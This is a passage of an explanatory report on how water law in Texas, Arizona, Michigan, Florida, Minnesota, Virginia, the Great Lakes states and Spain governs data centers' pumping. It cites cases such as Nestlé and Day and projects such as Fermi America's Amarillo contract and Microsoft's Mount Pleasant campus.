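The other main case concerns government limits on pumping. In 1994, two farmers bought 381 acres over the Edwards Aquifer to grow oats and peanuts and graze cattle, according to the Supreme Court of Texas. They asked the Edwards Aquifer Authority, which regulates the aquifer, for 700 acre-feet a year. The agency allowed them 14 because they couldn't prove that anyone had used more on that land during the historical period that counted.

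In *Edwards Aquifer Authority v. Day* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court held that landowners own the groundwater in place and that the government can't take it for public use without adequate compensation. The Authority could still refuse a permit for lack of historical use, but doing so risked a compensation claim, as *New Day for Groundwater Rights in Texas* (Healthcare Law Insights, 2012) explains. However, a limit on pumping isn't automatically a taking. *Texas Supreme Court Recognizes Property Interest In Groundwater In Place* (vLex) stresses that the court called regulation necessary. Its authors' firm had argued for this middle position in the case.

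Under *Day*, a farmer may have a claim against the government if a district stops the farmer from pumping, but usually has none against a neighboring data center that drains the same water. In that case, the farmer's main remedy is to drill deeper.

### What a groundwater district can require

Texas has about 100 groundwater conservation districts, local public bodies that regulate wells. They cover nearly 70 percent of the state, according to Gray Reed. Under the Texas Water Code, a district can require a permit for a large well, set its distance from other wells, cap how much it pumps and charge fees. Before granting the permit, the district considers whether the pumping would unreasonably affect existing permit holders and whether the applicant has agreed to avoid waste. Neighbors whose wells are at risk can ask for a formal hearing.

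Districts also set long-term targets for their aquifers. In Carson County, where Fermi America is building, the target is to have at least half the water in the Ogallala left after 50 years. The target allows for decline, so a permit there can meet every rule even as the aquifer is drawn down.

Some districts effectively cap large industrial pumping while others are more permissive, according to a 2026 legal alert on Mondaq. A small district that wants to be strict has to consider the cost of losing a lawsuit. A family of pecan growers sued the Edwards Aquifer Authority in 2006 over limits on their orchards, and in 2016, four years after *Day*, a jury put their loss at about $2.5 million. Uniform per-acre limits are probably safer for a district than refusing one data center, because every owner gets a share of the water.

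Outside the districts, landowners can pump almost without limit. A company there doesn't even need the after-the-fact hearing that New Mexico requires for an emergency replacement well. A developer comparing sites can take the district boundary into account.

The choice of regulator can matter as much as the rules. The Gulf Coast city of Corpus Christi turned to wells during a severe drought. DeGuzman and Clow (2026) report in *Corpus Christi Started Pumping Groundwater at "Lightning Speed"* that officials feared residents' objections would hamper the plan and arranged for a local entity to regulate the city's wells. A former head of the city's water department called the permitted volume "absolutely unfathomable".

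Landowners can also sell groundwater for use far away. Two cities and the Texas A&M University System sued to stop a project that would pump up to 89 million gallons a day for fast-growing towns in Central Texas, according to Texas Climate News' *'Water is the new oil' as Texas cities square off over aquifers* (2025). That is far more than most data centers would pump from their wells.

Anyone who leases out groundwater should also negotiate how the surface may be used. Gray Reed warns that the groundwater holder may use as much of the land above as it reasonably needs to reach the water, so a farmer could end up with wells and pipes in the middle of a field unless the lease restricts them.

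Tenant farmers have even less control, because the landlord normally owns the water. Cheyenne Buerger rented land near Haskell, Texas, until the landlord sold 600 acres for a Google data center. *Data center boom threatens Texas agriculture industry* (Lozano Carver, 2026) reports that Buerger got 60 days to finish the crop and leave.

### Fermi America and Amarillo's wells

Fermi America, co-founded by former Texas governor Rick Perry, wants to build one of the world's largest data center campuses near Amarillo. Fermi Inc.'s *Annual Report* (2026) describes a 5,236-acre site in Carson County, leased for 99 years from the Texas Tech University System, with up to 11 gigawatts of gas and nuclear power. The site lies over the Ogallala Aquifer, the region's main source of irrigation water. Users are draining the aquifer faster than it refills, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

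Fermi could have relied entirely on its own wells, but it went to the city first. The City of Amarillo's *Water Supply Agreement* (2025) lets Fermi buy up to 2.5 million gallons a day for 20 years from the city's well field in Carson County. That is 100 times what the railroad pumped in *East*. Fermi has to pay for two new wells, a pipeline connection and a backup generator, and hand them over to the city. If Fermi doesn't finish them by January 2027, the city has no duty to supply the water.

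The price is twice what a similar customer inside the city pays, and is almost certainly $8.72 per 1,000 gallons. The Amarillo Pioneer's *City Council Approves Water Deal With Fermi* (2025) gives it as $8.72 per gallon, which would come to $8 billion a year. At the likely rate, Fermi would pay about $8 million a year for the full volume, or $2,840 an acre-foot, but the contract sets no minimum purchase. The city promises on its *Fermi Project* page that the sale won't affect residential rates or the community's supply.

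In a drought, Fermi faces the same restrictions as the city's other customers, and the city isn't liable if drought or a supply failure prevents delivery. These terms are good for Amarillo's residents but don't help a farmer beside the well field. The contract gives outsiders no rights, and Carson County's voters don't elect Amarillo's council. The council has no say over whether the campus gets built, because the site is outside the city.

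The supply may grow beyond 2.5 million gallons. In its *Letter of Intent* (2025), the City of Amarillo expects the well field to deliver 5.5 million gallons a day after an expansion at the developer's expense. The city's *Non Binding MOU with Fermi America* (2025) describes a possible supply of 10 million gallons a day in three phases. In its *Shareholder Letter FY 2025* (2026), Fermi America claims control of up to 18.5 million.

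| | Million gallons a day | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract with Amarillo | 2.5 | 2,800 |
| City's estimate after expansion | 5.5 | 6,200 |
| Non-binding plan | 10 | 11,200 |
| All the supply Fermi says it controls | 18.5 | 20,700 |
| Stated need of the gas-fired plants | 3.8–5.2 | 4,300–5,800 |
| Amarillo's own use, according to its mayor | 50 | 56,000 |

The figure of 18.5 million gallons a day looks high. Even if it includes all 10 million gallons of the non-binding plan, 8.5 million a day would have to come from private wells. Fermi has a 30-year groundwater lease on about 2,542 acres in Carson County, which would have to yield 3.7 acre-feet per acre every year to supply that much. Panhandle districts commonly limit pumping to between one and two acre-feet per acre a year, and at two the lease would supply about 4.5 million gallons a day. Some of the adjoining parcels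 that Fermi is acquiring also come with groundwater, which may account for part of the gap.

Estimates of the campus's water needs are just as hard to reconcile. The figure for the gas-fired plants, 1.4 to 1.9 billion gallons a year, comes from company leaders, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas company plans massive power plants to fuel intelligence campus*. Fermi told shareholders that 2.5 million gallons a day would support about 2 gigawatts of generation, or 1.25 million per gigawatt. The alert on Mondaq puts the need at 10 to 21 million gallons a day per gigawatt for a data center and its power plant together. Fermi says that closed loops and cooling towers that run partly dry can cut water use by as much as 85 percent. That would lower the alert's range to 1.5 to 3.2 million, so reaching Fermi's figure would take slightly larger savings, even starting from the alert's lowest estimate.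 At Fermi's rate, 11 gigawatts would take nearly 14 million gallons a day.

Doris Smith, who farms land next to the site with her husband, told Oil & Gas Watch that the project's pumping could "reduce water to farmers to irrigate their land". Her fear is reasonable, although irrigation accounts for most of the pumping from the Ogallala. The signed contract alone covers enough water to irrigate nearly 1,900 acres to a depth of a foot and a half. Under *East*, the Smiths would have no claim against the city or Fermi if their wells dropped. They could oppose new well permits at the local groundwater district, and could sell or lease their own groundwater, possibly to Fermi.

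Supporters and opponents have both used misleading percentages. Council member David Prescott said that 10 million gallons a day would use only 0.32 percent a year of a 1.1 trillion gallon supply, according to *A high tech gamble* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Eagle's Tale. The arithmetic is about right, but it compares a yearly withdrawal with a supply that barely refills. If Amarillo drew its 50 million gallons a day entirely from that supply, the water would last about 60 years. Pumping another 10 million a day for Fermi would shorten that by about a decade, even though it is only a fraction of a percent of the supply each year. The city has other sources, so the water would last longer in either case.

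The opponents' petition, Action Network's *Our Water is Not for Sale*, puts the same 10 million gallons at roughly 32 percent of the region's total water use. That can't be right, because the region would then use about 31 million gallons a day, less than the mayor's figure for Amarillo alone.

For now, Fermi may draw less water from the aquifer than either side expected. The company's first prospective tenant withdrew from a $150 million funding agreement in December 2025. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Panhandle Nuclear AI Project Stalls, CEO Fired* reported that Fermi still had no client and that its board had dismissed the chief executive. But the water arrangements could outlast the company's present plans, because the groundwater lease runs for 30 years and the city contract lets Fermi transfer its rights to affiliates or pledge them to lenders without the city's consent.

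### Arizona's managed areas

Arizona also left groundwater largely to landowners until cities, mines and farms were draining the aquifers around Phoenix and Tucson. The federal government threatened to withhold money for a canal from the Colorado River unless the state acted. In 1980, the legislature passed the Groundwater Management Act, which created active management areas around Phoenix, Tucson and Prescott and in the farming county of Pinal. The state has since added others, including one in Douglas after a local vote in 2022.

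In an active management area, nobody may irrigate new farmland, and large users have to meter their wells and report what they pump. The Act's goal for Phoenix, Tucson and Prescott was "safe yield" by 2025, meaning that users pump no more groundwater than natural and deliberate recharge replace. The Act doesn't impose automatic cuts if an area misses the goal.

A data center company in one of these areas can buy water from a city or private water company. It can also pump its own in several ways:

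| Right or permit | Where the water comes from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 right | Farmland that the owner has permanently retired | Usually 3 acre-feet per acre; tied to that land |
| Type 2 right | Industrial or other non-farm pumping from before the Act | Fixed yearly volume; the owner can sell or lease it within the same area |
| General industrial use permit | New pumping outside the service area of a city or water company | Up to 50 years, if the state approves |
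| Small exempt well | A pump of at most 35 gallons a minute | Usually 10 acre-feet a year for a business |

The company would have to retire about 237 acres of irrigated land to obtain 710 acre-feet through a Type 1 right. A Type 2 right is more convenient because the company can use the water at another location. A dry-cooled site might need only the exempt well. If a city refuses to serve a project, as Tucson did in 2025, the developer may still be able to get water in one of these ways.

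Arizona generally won't approve a large new well if it would lower the water in a neighbor's existing well by more than 10 feet over five years. Texas's rule of capture doesn't give neighbors this protection. But Arizona applies the test to one well at a time. In the imaginary aquifer, the data center lowers the average water table by less than 8 inches in five years, so it could pass if no other well is too close. Ten more data centers could each pass in the same way.

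The state also sets conservation rules for large cooling towers, which require operators to keep recirculating the water until its minerals reach a set concentration before draining it. This reduces waste at each tower but doesn't limit how many towers a company can build.

### Why houses need a 100-year supply and factories don't

In an active management area, a developer who divides land into six or more lots for sale must show that the homes will have enough water for 100 years. The developer can prove a supply directly or get service from a city that the state has already approved. In June 2023, the state projected that wells in the Phoenix area would fall about 4 percent short of demand over the next century, and it stopped approving new subdivisions that relied on local groundwater.

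The rule doesn't apply directly to a data center on a single parcel, because that isn't a subdivision. An acre-foot supplies roughly three Arizona homes for a year, so 2,130 houses would need about 710 acre-feet annually. Their developer would have to prove that this supply would last 100 years, but a company could pump the same amount for cooling under a Type 2 right without that proof.

The difference made sense as consumer protection. Arizona had a history of swindlers selling desert lots with no water, and a family can't easily check an aquifer or move away when it fails. A technology company can hire hydrologists and bear its own risk. But the rule now also helps decide who can keep drawing on a shrinking aquifer. The distinction is hard to defend for that purpose, because the data center depletes the aquifer as much as the houses do, or more if the houses' wastewater goes back underground.

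The rule affects data centers indirectly. A city with state approval has to show a 100-year supply for its whole service area, including industry. If it promises 710 acre-feet to a data center, it has less left for new housing, which gives it a reason to refuse or to ask for a dry-cooled design.

### Outside the managed areas

Most of Arizona's land is outside the active management areas. A landowner there files a notice with the state before drilling and may then pump any amount for a reasonable use on the land. The state usually doesn't require a meter or a yearly report. In a few basins it has banned new irrigated fields, but the ban covers only farming, so a data center could still drill there.

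Arizona law restricts moving groundwater out of most rural basins, which protects their groundwater from cities that want more water. But the restriction gives a company that wants cheap, unregulated water a reason to build in the basin itself.

With so little regulation to rely on, Arizona's attorney general sued Fondomonte, a Saudi-owned company that grows alfalfa in the state's western desert, under nuisance law in December 2024. The suit alleged that the company's pumping had dried up wells and made the land sink. The state could use the same theory against a data center, but it would have to show that one company's pumping caused the damage, which is expensive to prove in a basin where wells aren't metered.

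## Riparian rights and state permits in wetter states

Most eastern states apply riparian rights and a test of reasonable use, so a farm has no priority date to enforce against a data center. State legislatures have added permit requirements, which vary widely in strictness. The same company might face a mandatory hearing in Florida and need no permit for its wells in parts of Virginia.

Michigan has a useful precedent on large commercial pumping, and data center companies are moving into the state. A vote in Van Buren Township cleared the way for Michigan's second hyperscale site (House, 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center*).

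### What a neighbor has to prove

Under the older English rule, each riparian owner could insist on the river's natural flow, which left little water for anyone upstream to consume. American judges relaxed the rule so that mills could share a stream. In *Dumont v. Kellogg* (1874), a mill owner complained that another mill upstream was reducing the flow. The Michigan Supreme Court held that arriving first gave the downstream owner no better claim, and that the upstream mill was liable only if its use was unreasonable.

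In *Michigan Citizens for Water Conservation v Nestlé Waters North America Inc* (2005), the Michigan Court of Appeals updated that test and extended it to disputes between well owners and owners of riverside land. To win, neighbors have to show that their own use of the water is reasonable and that the newcomer substantially interferes with it. Boating, fishing and a quiet view of the stream qualify as reasonable uses, as does the value the stream adds to the land beside it.

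This limits who can sue. A nonprofit group can bring a case for members who own affected land, but someone who only cares about the river usually can't. In the Nestlé case, the plaintiffs lost their environmental claims over a pond and three wetlands because the water lay on a private hunting reserve that none of them used. The state's supreme court also denied them standing on those waters in 2007, according to Michigan Citizens for Water Conservation's *Our Timeline*. The court loosened its general standing rules in 2010.

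Once neighbors show substantial harm, the court weighs it against the purpose of each use, how well each use suits the place, the benefits, and whether the newcomer needs that much water. Drinking and household needs come before any commercial use. Uses on the land where the water comes from get some preference over uses elsewhere. Courts also give existing uses some weight, because people need to be able to plan.

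### Four wells on a small stream

In December 2000, Nestlé's predecessor bought the groundwater rights to a property in Mecosta County. It drilled four wells there and built a bottling plant about 12 miles away. State permits allowed the wells to pump 400 gallons a minute, or about 645 acre-feet a year. The 100-megawatt data center from the earlier examples uses a similar amount, 710 acre-feet a year, so the case is a fair guide to how a Michigan court might treat such a data center.

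Most of the pumped water would otherwise have reached the Dead Stream. The trial judge found that pumping at the full rate would take 345 gallons a minute from the stream, about 24 percent of its base flow (the flow that groundwater sustains between rains). The stream would drop two inches, grow warmer, fill with plants and eventually narrow by more than four feet. In November 2003, the judge ordered Nestlé to stop all pumping within 21 days. The appeals court suspended the order and let the company pump 250 gallons a minute during the appeal.

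Two years later, the appeals court rejected the trial judge's rule that put river owners ahead of any well that reduced their flow. Instead, it balanced the two sides' interests itself. The table shows how it weighed the main factors and how they might apply to a data center.

| Factor | Nestlé's wells | Data center evaporating water on its own land |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Commercial, and the water left the land, so the neighbors got some preference | Commercial, but the water serves the land it comes from |
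| Suitability of the place | Small stream used for recreation; counted against Nestlé | Depends on the size of the river or aquifer |
| Harm and benefits | Damage to the stream against 140 jobs and tax revenue; favored neither side | Often more tax revenue, but few permanent jobs for its size |
| Need for that much water | Nestlé could bring in water from elsewhere; counted heavily against it | The operator could use dry cooling and more electricity |
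| Ability to bear the loss | Nestlé could spread the cost more easily than its neighbors | Probably the same |

The preference for on-site use makes little sense for evaporative cooling. Water that evaporates from a cooling tower is lost to the stream just like water trucked away from a bottling plant, yet the data center's use looks more local. A sensible court would give this factor little weight and focus on need, where a data center that uses evaporative cooling has a much weaker case.

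The court concluded that taking 24 percent of the stream's base flow was more than a "fair participation" in the common supply. But Nestlé was also a legitimate user, and the neighbors might have to put up with some loss. The judges didn't know what pumping rate would satisfy both sides, so they sent that question back to the trial court.

The parties settled in January 2006, agreeing that Nestlé could pump an average of 218 gallons a minute (PR Newswire, 2006), a little over half of what the state's permits allowed. The permits had not protected Nestlé from its neighbors' claim, and a data center company's permit in a state like Michigan might not protect it from a similar one.

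The decision helps companies in one respect. Earlier Michigan cases had generally treated taking river water for use away from riverside land as unreasonable in itself. The appeals court made the place of use one factor among several. Jim Olson, the plaintiffs' lawyer, said the judges had "changed the common law", according to Wayne State University (2016). A company that wants to pipe well water to a data center some miles away now has a better argument than it did before 2005.

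### Why the remedy usually comes after the damage

Michigan Citizens for Water Conservation, the residents' group, sued in June 2001 and asked the judge to stop construction of the bottling plant. The judge refused because construction itself wouldn't drain a stream. But the judge warned that the company would be building at its own risk and couldn't later cite its investment as a reason to let it pump.

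To get an injunction, neighbors have to show a real and imminent danger of irreparable injury. This is hard to show before anyone pumps, because the only evidence is a computer model and the company will have its own. In the Nestlé case, some of the best evidence came from experts who had watched water levels fall while the wells pumped far below their permitted rate. The law firm McDonald Hopkins advises landowners in *The next water war* to pay for a survey of their springs and wells before a data center arrives, since they can't prove a change without a baseline.

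Some kinds of harm can be adequately remedied after they occur. In *Schenk v. City of Ann Arbor* (1917), the city had pumped about 3.8 million gallons a day and a neighbor's well had failed. The neighbor lowered the well by three feet, recovered the water supply and received damages, but no injunction. Michigan State University's *An Overview of Existing Water Law in Michigan* repeats advice that farmers whose irrigation dries up a neighbor's well should offer to deepen it and treat the cost as an irrigation expense. A data center could easily afford to do the same for every house on its road. But a depleted stream can't be fixed this way, which is why the court in the Nestlé case preferred an injunction to damages.

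A company may have spent billions of dollars on a data center by the time a court limits its pumping. Judges consider the hardship to each side when they set the terms of an injunction, and not all of them will give a warning like the one Nestlé got.

The timing of any limits would also be a problem for a data center. The *Amended and Final Stipulated Order* (2009), which ended the Nestlé case after eight years, tied pumping to the season and to stream gauge readings. If Nestlé pumped less in summer (the order's example was an average of 135 gallons a minute), it could make up the difference in winter by pumping up to 290 gallons a minute. A bottler can store its product or bring in water from another source, but the 100-megawatt site needs about 440 gallons a minute on average, and more in July, when streams are low.

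### Dividing 80 units without priority dates

Suppose the farm, the city and the data center on the imaginary river all have riparian rights and want 60, 30 and 20 units of water. If the river yields only 80 units and a court cuts everyone by the same percentage, each gets about 73 percent of what it wants, or about 44 units for the farm, 22 for the city and 15 for the data center.

Courts could divide the water in other ways under the reasonable use test, as the last two columns of the table show. In one, the court gives the city 12 units for household needs, then cuts all remaining demand by the same percentage. In the other, it decides that the data center could run its dry coolers and needs only 5 units, then cuts everyone's reasonable demand equally.

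| | Demand | Oldest right first | Equal percentage | Households first | Data center needs only 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 60 | 60 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 50.5 |
| City | 30 | 20 | 21.8 | 24.5 | 25.3 |
| Data center | 20 | 0 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 4.2 |

Compared with priority, an equal cut moves about 16 units from the farm to the other users. Most of that goes to the data center, and the city does slightly better. A company choosing between two otherwise similar sites would therefore prefer the riparian river, at least for the first few years.

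The preference might not last, because riparian rights don't protect the first data center from a second. If a second one also wants 20 units, an equal division of 80 units gives each data center about 12 and reduces the farm's share to 37, even though the farm has changed nothing. Under priority, the second data center wouldn't affect anyone else's supply. A court can soften this by giving weight to existing uses, but neither the farm nor its bank can know in advance how much.

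Riparian users who can't agree on how to share a river during a drought have to sue, and the drought may be over before the trial starts. Under prior appropriation, a state official can order the newest users to stop taking water on the day the flow drops.

### How permits changed riparian rights

These weaknesses are the main reason eastern states added permits. While the Nestlé appeal was pending in 2005, Michigan's governor, Jennifer Granholm, argued that the state couldn't manage water use consistently without a comprehensive law (State of Michigan's *State to regulate some groundwater withdrawals*, 2005). The legislature passed several acts the following year.

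Michigan's permit system supplements common-law riparian rights rather than replacing them. According to McDonald Hopkins, anyone planning to withdraw 100,000 gallons a day or more has to register and run the proposal through a state screening tool, which estimates the effect on nearby streams. Only projects above 2 million gallons a day need a full permit. Neighbors can still sue under the reasonable use test. They can also complain to the state about a failing well, and the state can order the pumper to restore their supply or pay compensation.

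A 1972 Florida law largely replaced common-law rights to consume water with permits, which five regional water management districts issue for a fixed term. When water runs short, a district can restrict whole classes of users under its shortage plan without waiting for a trial. Spain and England use a similar system of administrative allocation.

How much a permit system helps the neighbors depends on which projects need a permit and what the agency has to consider.

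### Florida's SB 484

Florida's rules for large data centers took effect on July 1, 2026, after passing the Senate 31–6 and the House 92–16, according to Florida State University College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework*. They apply to any single location with a data center and an expected peak load of at least 50 megawatts, including sites that several companies share.

The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026) requires an applicant to show that the use is "reasonable-beneficial", won't interfere with any existing legal use, and is consistent with the public interest. If the applicant succeeds, the agency has to issue the permit. Florida has applied the same test to other water users for decades. The second requirement gives existing permit holders some of the security that a priority date provides in the West.

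The act adds a rule that the agency can't issue a permit if local zoning or the local comprehensive plan prohibits the use, so a county can block a project that passes every hydrological test. It also requires a hearing on every large data center's application, however little water the applicant requests, and on any later change to the permit. An applicant requesting at least 100,000 gallons a day must also itemize its sources, uses and losses and submit a conservation plan.

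The state must also require reclaimed water (treated wastewater) in place of some or all of the river water or groundwater when that is practical. The statute makes this a duty, although Anderson and Stellato's summary heading uses the word "may". The duty applies only if a suitable source already has its permits, pipes with enough capacity reach the property boundary, the applicant can connect, and the use is environmentally, economically and technically feasible and compatible with any discharge permit.

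The condition about pipes is the weakest part of the act. A developer who buys land a mile from the nearest reclaimed-water line has no duty to extend it, even if the extension would cost a tiny fraction of the project's budget. A better rule would compare the cost of the pipe with the harm from using fresh water.

The 50-megawatt threshold is also a poor guide to water use. A site just below it, at the WUE of 1.8 that Cooley and Shimabuku cite for AI facilities, could use roughly half a million gallons a day and face only the ordinary permit rules. A dry-cooled site ten times as large would need a hearing if it applied for a small well. And because the new section applies to permits for data center applicants, a company may never have to apply if it buys water from a city that already has enough under its own permit.

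### Minnesota's rule for large water users

Minnesota's rule, which Anderson and Stellato reprint, bases its threshold on water use instead of electricity use. It covers data centers that apply to consume more than 100 million gallons a year (about 307 acre-feet) and existing permit holders that plan to supply that much to a data center. A city therefore can't avoid the review by selling water under a permit it already has. This makes the rule stronger than Florida's for data centers that buy their water from a city, as most do.

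The 100-megawatt site would take in about 231 million gallons a year at a WUE of 1, and would exceed the threshold even if it consumed only 80 percent of that. At the modeled national average of 0.36, it would take in about 83 million gallons and avoid the rule. The rule therefore gives companies a reasonable incentive to choose efficient cooling. But for a company with its own supply, the threshold applies to each "new or additional" use, so the company might also avoid the rule by expanding in steps of 90 million gallons.

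For projects above the threshold, the state must ensure that public health, safety and welfare are adequately protected. It must also ensure that water-saving measures are "reasonably considered", including closed loops, reclaimed water and efforts to replenish the watershed. A company could presumably consider dry cooling, explain why it costs too much and still use evaporative cooling. The state can require a pumping test of the aquifer if it needs one to judge the effect on the public.

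Minnesota law also specifies more clearly than most eastern states' laws who loses water in a shortage. It puts household supply first, then small users, then irrigation and food processing. Other large industrial uses, including data centers, rank below all of these and below power plants. Buying water from a city doesn't improve a data center's rank, because the household category excludes industrial and commercial customers of municipal systems. On the imaginary river, the city's households and then the farm would get water before the data center. Unlike a system based on priority dates, this ranking would protect a farm that started irrigating last year as much as one that started in 1890.

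### What Virginia's permits miss

Virginia has more data center capacity than anywhere else in the world, but its water permits weren't designed for the industry. *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*, a University of Illinois and Lincoln Institute of Land Policy paper by Privette, Cai and colleagues, describes the gaps.

A new non-farm user needs a permit to take more than 10,000 gallons a day from a non-tidal river, a threshold low enough to cover almost any data center that uses evaporative cooling. On tidal water, the threshold is 2 million gallons a day. For groundwater, the state requires permits only in designated management areas, mainly in the east, for withdrawals of at least 300,000 gallons a month. Elsewhere, a company can usually drill without a permit, even into an aquifer that is a community's only source of water. It has to report its yearly withdrawals if they are large enough,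 but the reporting requirement doesn't let the state refuse them.

Most Virginia data centers buy water from utilities, so the state permit covers the utility's total withdrawal, not each data center's use. A utility with unused capacity can add several data centers before it needs a new permit. Each customer's use may not be visible in the utility's total, and bills can also be unreliable. In one Georgia case, data center water use went unbilled.

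Virginia's official water statistics don't list data centers separately, so the 2024 study for the state's legislature estimated their use from utility records. It found they used about 2.1 billion gallons in 2023, 86 percent more than in 2019 but less than 0.5 percent of the state's withdrawals. Eleven buildings used more than 50 million gallons each, and one used about 243 million. More than a third of the water was reclaimed, which reduced the pressure on rivers and wells.

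Yearly totals can hide how much water data centers use on peak days. Privette and colleagues cite a forecast for the Washington area in which data centers' average consumption rises from 4 million gallons a day in 2025 to 22.2 million in 2050, while peak-day consumption rises from 14.3 million to 80.5 million. A permit review based on the average would therefore leave out almost three-quarters of the demand on the hottest day, when the Potomac may also be low.

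Virginia has no system that automatically cuts off some users in a drought. No agency adds up the effects of all proposed data centers before approving the next one, so each project can look harmless on its own. Arizona's one-well-at-a-time test had the same problem, although data centers in Virginia often share a utility instead of an aquifer.

Privette and colleagues want applicants to state their average and peak withdrawals, consumption and return flows before they get a permit, and want officials to review each applicant together with other large users in the watershed. They point to Minnesota, which requires large prospective users to disclose their expected water use before applying. This seems right. With better figures, Virginia officials would know when a river can't support another data center, but they would still need the power to refuse one that buys from a utility or drills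 outside a management area.

### The Great Lakes Compact

The Great Lakes Compact also bans most new or larger diversions of water out of the lakes' drainage basin. This agreement among eight states took effect in December 2008 with Congress's approval. Ontario and Québec follow a parallel agreement.

The ban matters to data centers because the basin boundary can be only a few miles from the shore, so a company building near Lake Michigan may have no right to its water. The main exceptions are for public water supplies in communities that straddle the boundary, or that lie outside the basin in a county that straddles it. The community generally has to return the water to the basin after use, minus an allowance for what it consumes.

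The Compact does much less to limit use inside the basin. It counts evaporation as consumption, not diversion, even though much of the vapor blows out of the basin. A state must give the other states and the two provinces notice and a chance to comment only if a project would consume more than 5 million gallons a day. A data center campus drawing nearly 800 megawatts could evaporate one liter per kilowatt-hour and stay below that threshold.

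Below that level, each state decides when to apply the Compact's standards, which include efficient use and no significant harm to the environment. The thresholds in the table come from the Conference of Great Lakes St. Lawrence Governors & Premiers' *Data Centers in the Great Lakes St. Lawrence Region* and apply to companies that withdraw their own water. The last column uses the 100-megawatt site's yearly average of about 630,000 gallons a day.

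| State | Withdrawal that triggers a permit (gallons a day) | Would the site need one? |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 10,000 | Yes |
| New York | 100,000 | Yes |
| Pennsylvania | 100,000 | Yes |
| Wisconsin | 100,000 (general permit); 1 million (individual permit) | General permit only |
| Indiana | 100,000 from salmon and trout streams; 1 million from other rivers and wells; 5 million from Lake Michigan | Only on a salmon or trout stream |
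| Ohio | 1 million from rivers and wells; 2.5 million from Lake Erie | No |
| Michigan | 2 million | No |

Some of these answers could change in practice. Several states average withdrawals over 30 or 90 days, and a site that evaporates most of its water in summer could exceed an average of 1 million gallons a day over that period. Michigan and New York go by pump capacity, which operators size for the hottest day. Illinois is a special case because a Supreme Court decree caps its total diversion from Lake Michigan.

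### Racine's diversion and Microsoft's campus

The village of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, straddles the edge of the Lake Michigan basin, so part of it drains to the lake and part to the Mississippi. In April 2018, the state's Department of Natural Resources (DNR) let the neighboring city of Racine send up to 7 million gallons of lake water a day to the Mississippi side. Racine applied because Mount Pleasant has no water utility, according to the Wisconsin DNR's *City of Racine Diversion*.

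Most of the water was for a planned factory, where the electronics company Foxconn expected to use 5.8 million gallons a day, and nearby businesses would use the rest (Milwaukee Riverkeeper's *Racine Diversion*). Opponents argued that the exception was for public water supplies, not for one private customer. The Compact defines a public supply as one that serves "largely residential customers" but may also serve industry. The case therefore depended on whether to apply that definition to the whole Racine system or only to the area receiving the diverted water. The Wisconsin DNR pointed out that Racine's utility already served more than 5,000 residential customers in Mount Pleasant.

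An administrative law judge upheld the approval in June 2019. The opponents still disagreed but didn't appeal (Midwest Environmental Advocates' *City of Racine Diversion Challenge*, 2019). Their reading seems closer to the purpose of the exception, which was to keep towns from running out of drinking water. Under the state's reading, almost any industrial site in a straddling community could qualify if the local utility serves enough households elsewhere.

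Foxconn built far less than planned, and Microsoft is now building a data center campus on land once meant for the factory. Racine's diversion averaged 70,165 gallons a day in 2025, 1 percent of the limit, according to Wisconsin DNR's *2026 Documentation of Reporting Requirements for the City of Racine Diversion* (2026). Because the approval belongs to Racine, the city can supply Microsoft from the unused 99 percent without asking for a new diversion. In Idaho, by contrast, a private owner can lose a water right after five years without using it.

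Racine's projections suggest that Microsoft will need little of this water. The city released them only after Milwaukee Riverkeeper sued (FOX6 News' *Microsoft in Wisconsin; new $4B investment in Mount Pleasant datacenter*). The first phase would use up to 234,000 gallons on a peak day and 2.8 million in a year. Later phases would raise these figures to 702,000 and 8.4 million (Vernon Reporter's *Racine releases records showing Microsoft data center would use 8 million gallons*). The yearly total equals about 12 days of peak use, which is plausible for a campus that evaporates water only in very hot weather. Even at its peak, the campus would use a tenth of what Racine may divert.

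On such a day, the campus would return about 243,000 gallons as wastewater, according to Wisconsin Public Radio, and so consume about 459,000, less than a tenth of the 5 million gallons that would require notice to the other states and provinces. A Microsoft official said in May 2026 that the company didn't expect its data centers in the region to reach the threshold for greater review (Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Doesn’t Fear Review of Its Data Centers by Great Lakes Compact*, 2026).

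The projections may already be out of date. The village has approved up to 15 data centers (Lehr, 2026, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*). In October 2026, its planners backed a revised design with fewer buildings but more than 5.8 million square feet (Casey, 2026, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*). If the new buildings use the same cooling, the campus's water use should still be well within Racine's diversion limit. But if Microsoft switched to cooling towers that evaporated one liter per kilowatt-hour, about 1.1 gigawatts of computing would use the entire diversion.

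The state would also need better measurements to know how much water returns to the lake. Racine reported that users in the diversion area consumed 64 percent of their water in 2025, but the DNR warned that the wastewater figures were probably imprecise. The meters were built for the much larger flows that Foxconn was supposed to produce.

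## Government licenses in Spain, England, Chile and Uruguay

In Spain, England, Chile and Uruguay, a company that wants its own water supply normally needs a water right from a public agency, or must acquire one granted earlier to someone else. Using the water first or owning land on the riverbank is not enough. The agency can refuse, set conditions or demand more evidence, so the protection of existing users depends heavily on what it examines and what the law lets it ignore.

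### Amazon's request for canal water in Spain

Spain's rivers and aquifers belong to the state. To draw water from them, a company applies for a concession, a right to use a set volume for a stated purpose for at most 75 years. A basin authority, a national body that manages one large river system, decides on applications for rivers that cross regional borders.

Amazon has applied for a water concession for a data center in Zaragoza, in northeastern Spain. In June 2025, the Ebro's basin authority, the Confederación Hidrográfica del Ebro (2025), announced that the company wanted up to 204,697 cubic meters (166 acre-feet) a year from the Canal Imperial, an eighteenth-century canal that carries Ebro water to farms and towns. At the proposed maximum rate of 26.30 liters a second, Amazon would use up its yearly volume in 90 days, which fits a site that evaporates water mainly in summer.

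The notice gave rivals one month to submit their own projects for the same water, as long as they didn't request more than twice Amazon's flow. An irrigators' group that applied on the last day of that month would compete with Amazon on equal terms, whereas in Idaho the first complete application gets the earlier priority date. If the projects are otherwise equal, Spanish law favors the one that uses water more rationally and better protects its surroundings.

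The authority then checks whether the request fits the basin plan, which sets out how much water is available and for which uses. It invites objections from the public and consults the regional government before it refuses the request or offers a concession with conditions. The law normally allows 18 months for this process, after which an applicant can treat silence as a refusal and go to court. The June 2025 notice seems to be the latest public step in Amazon's case.

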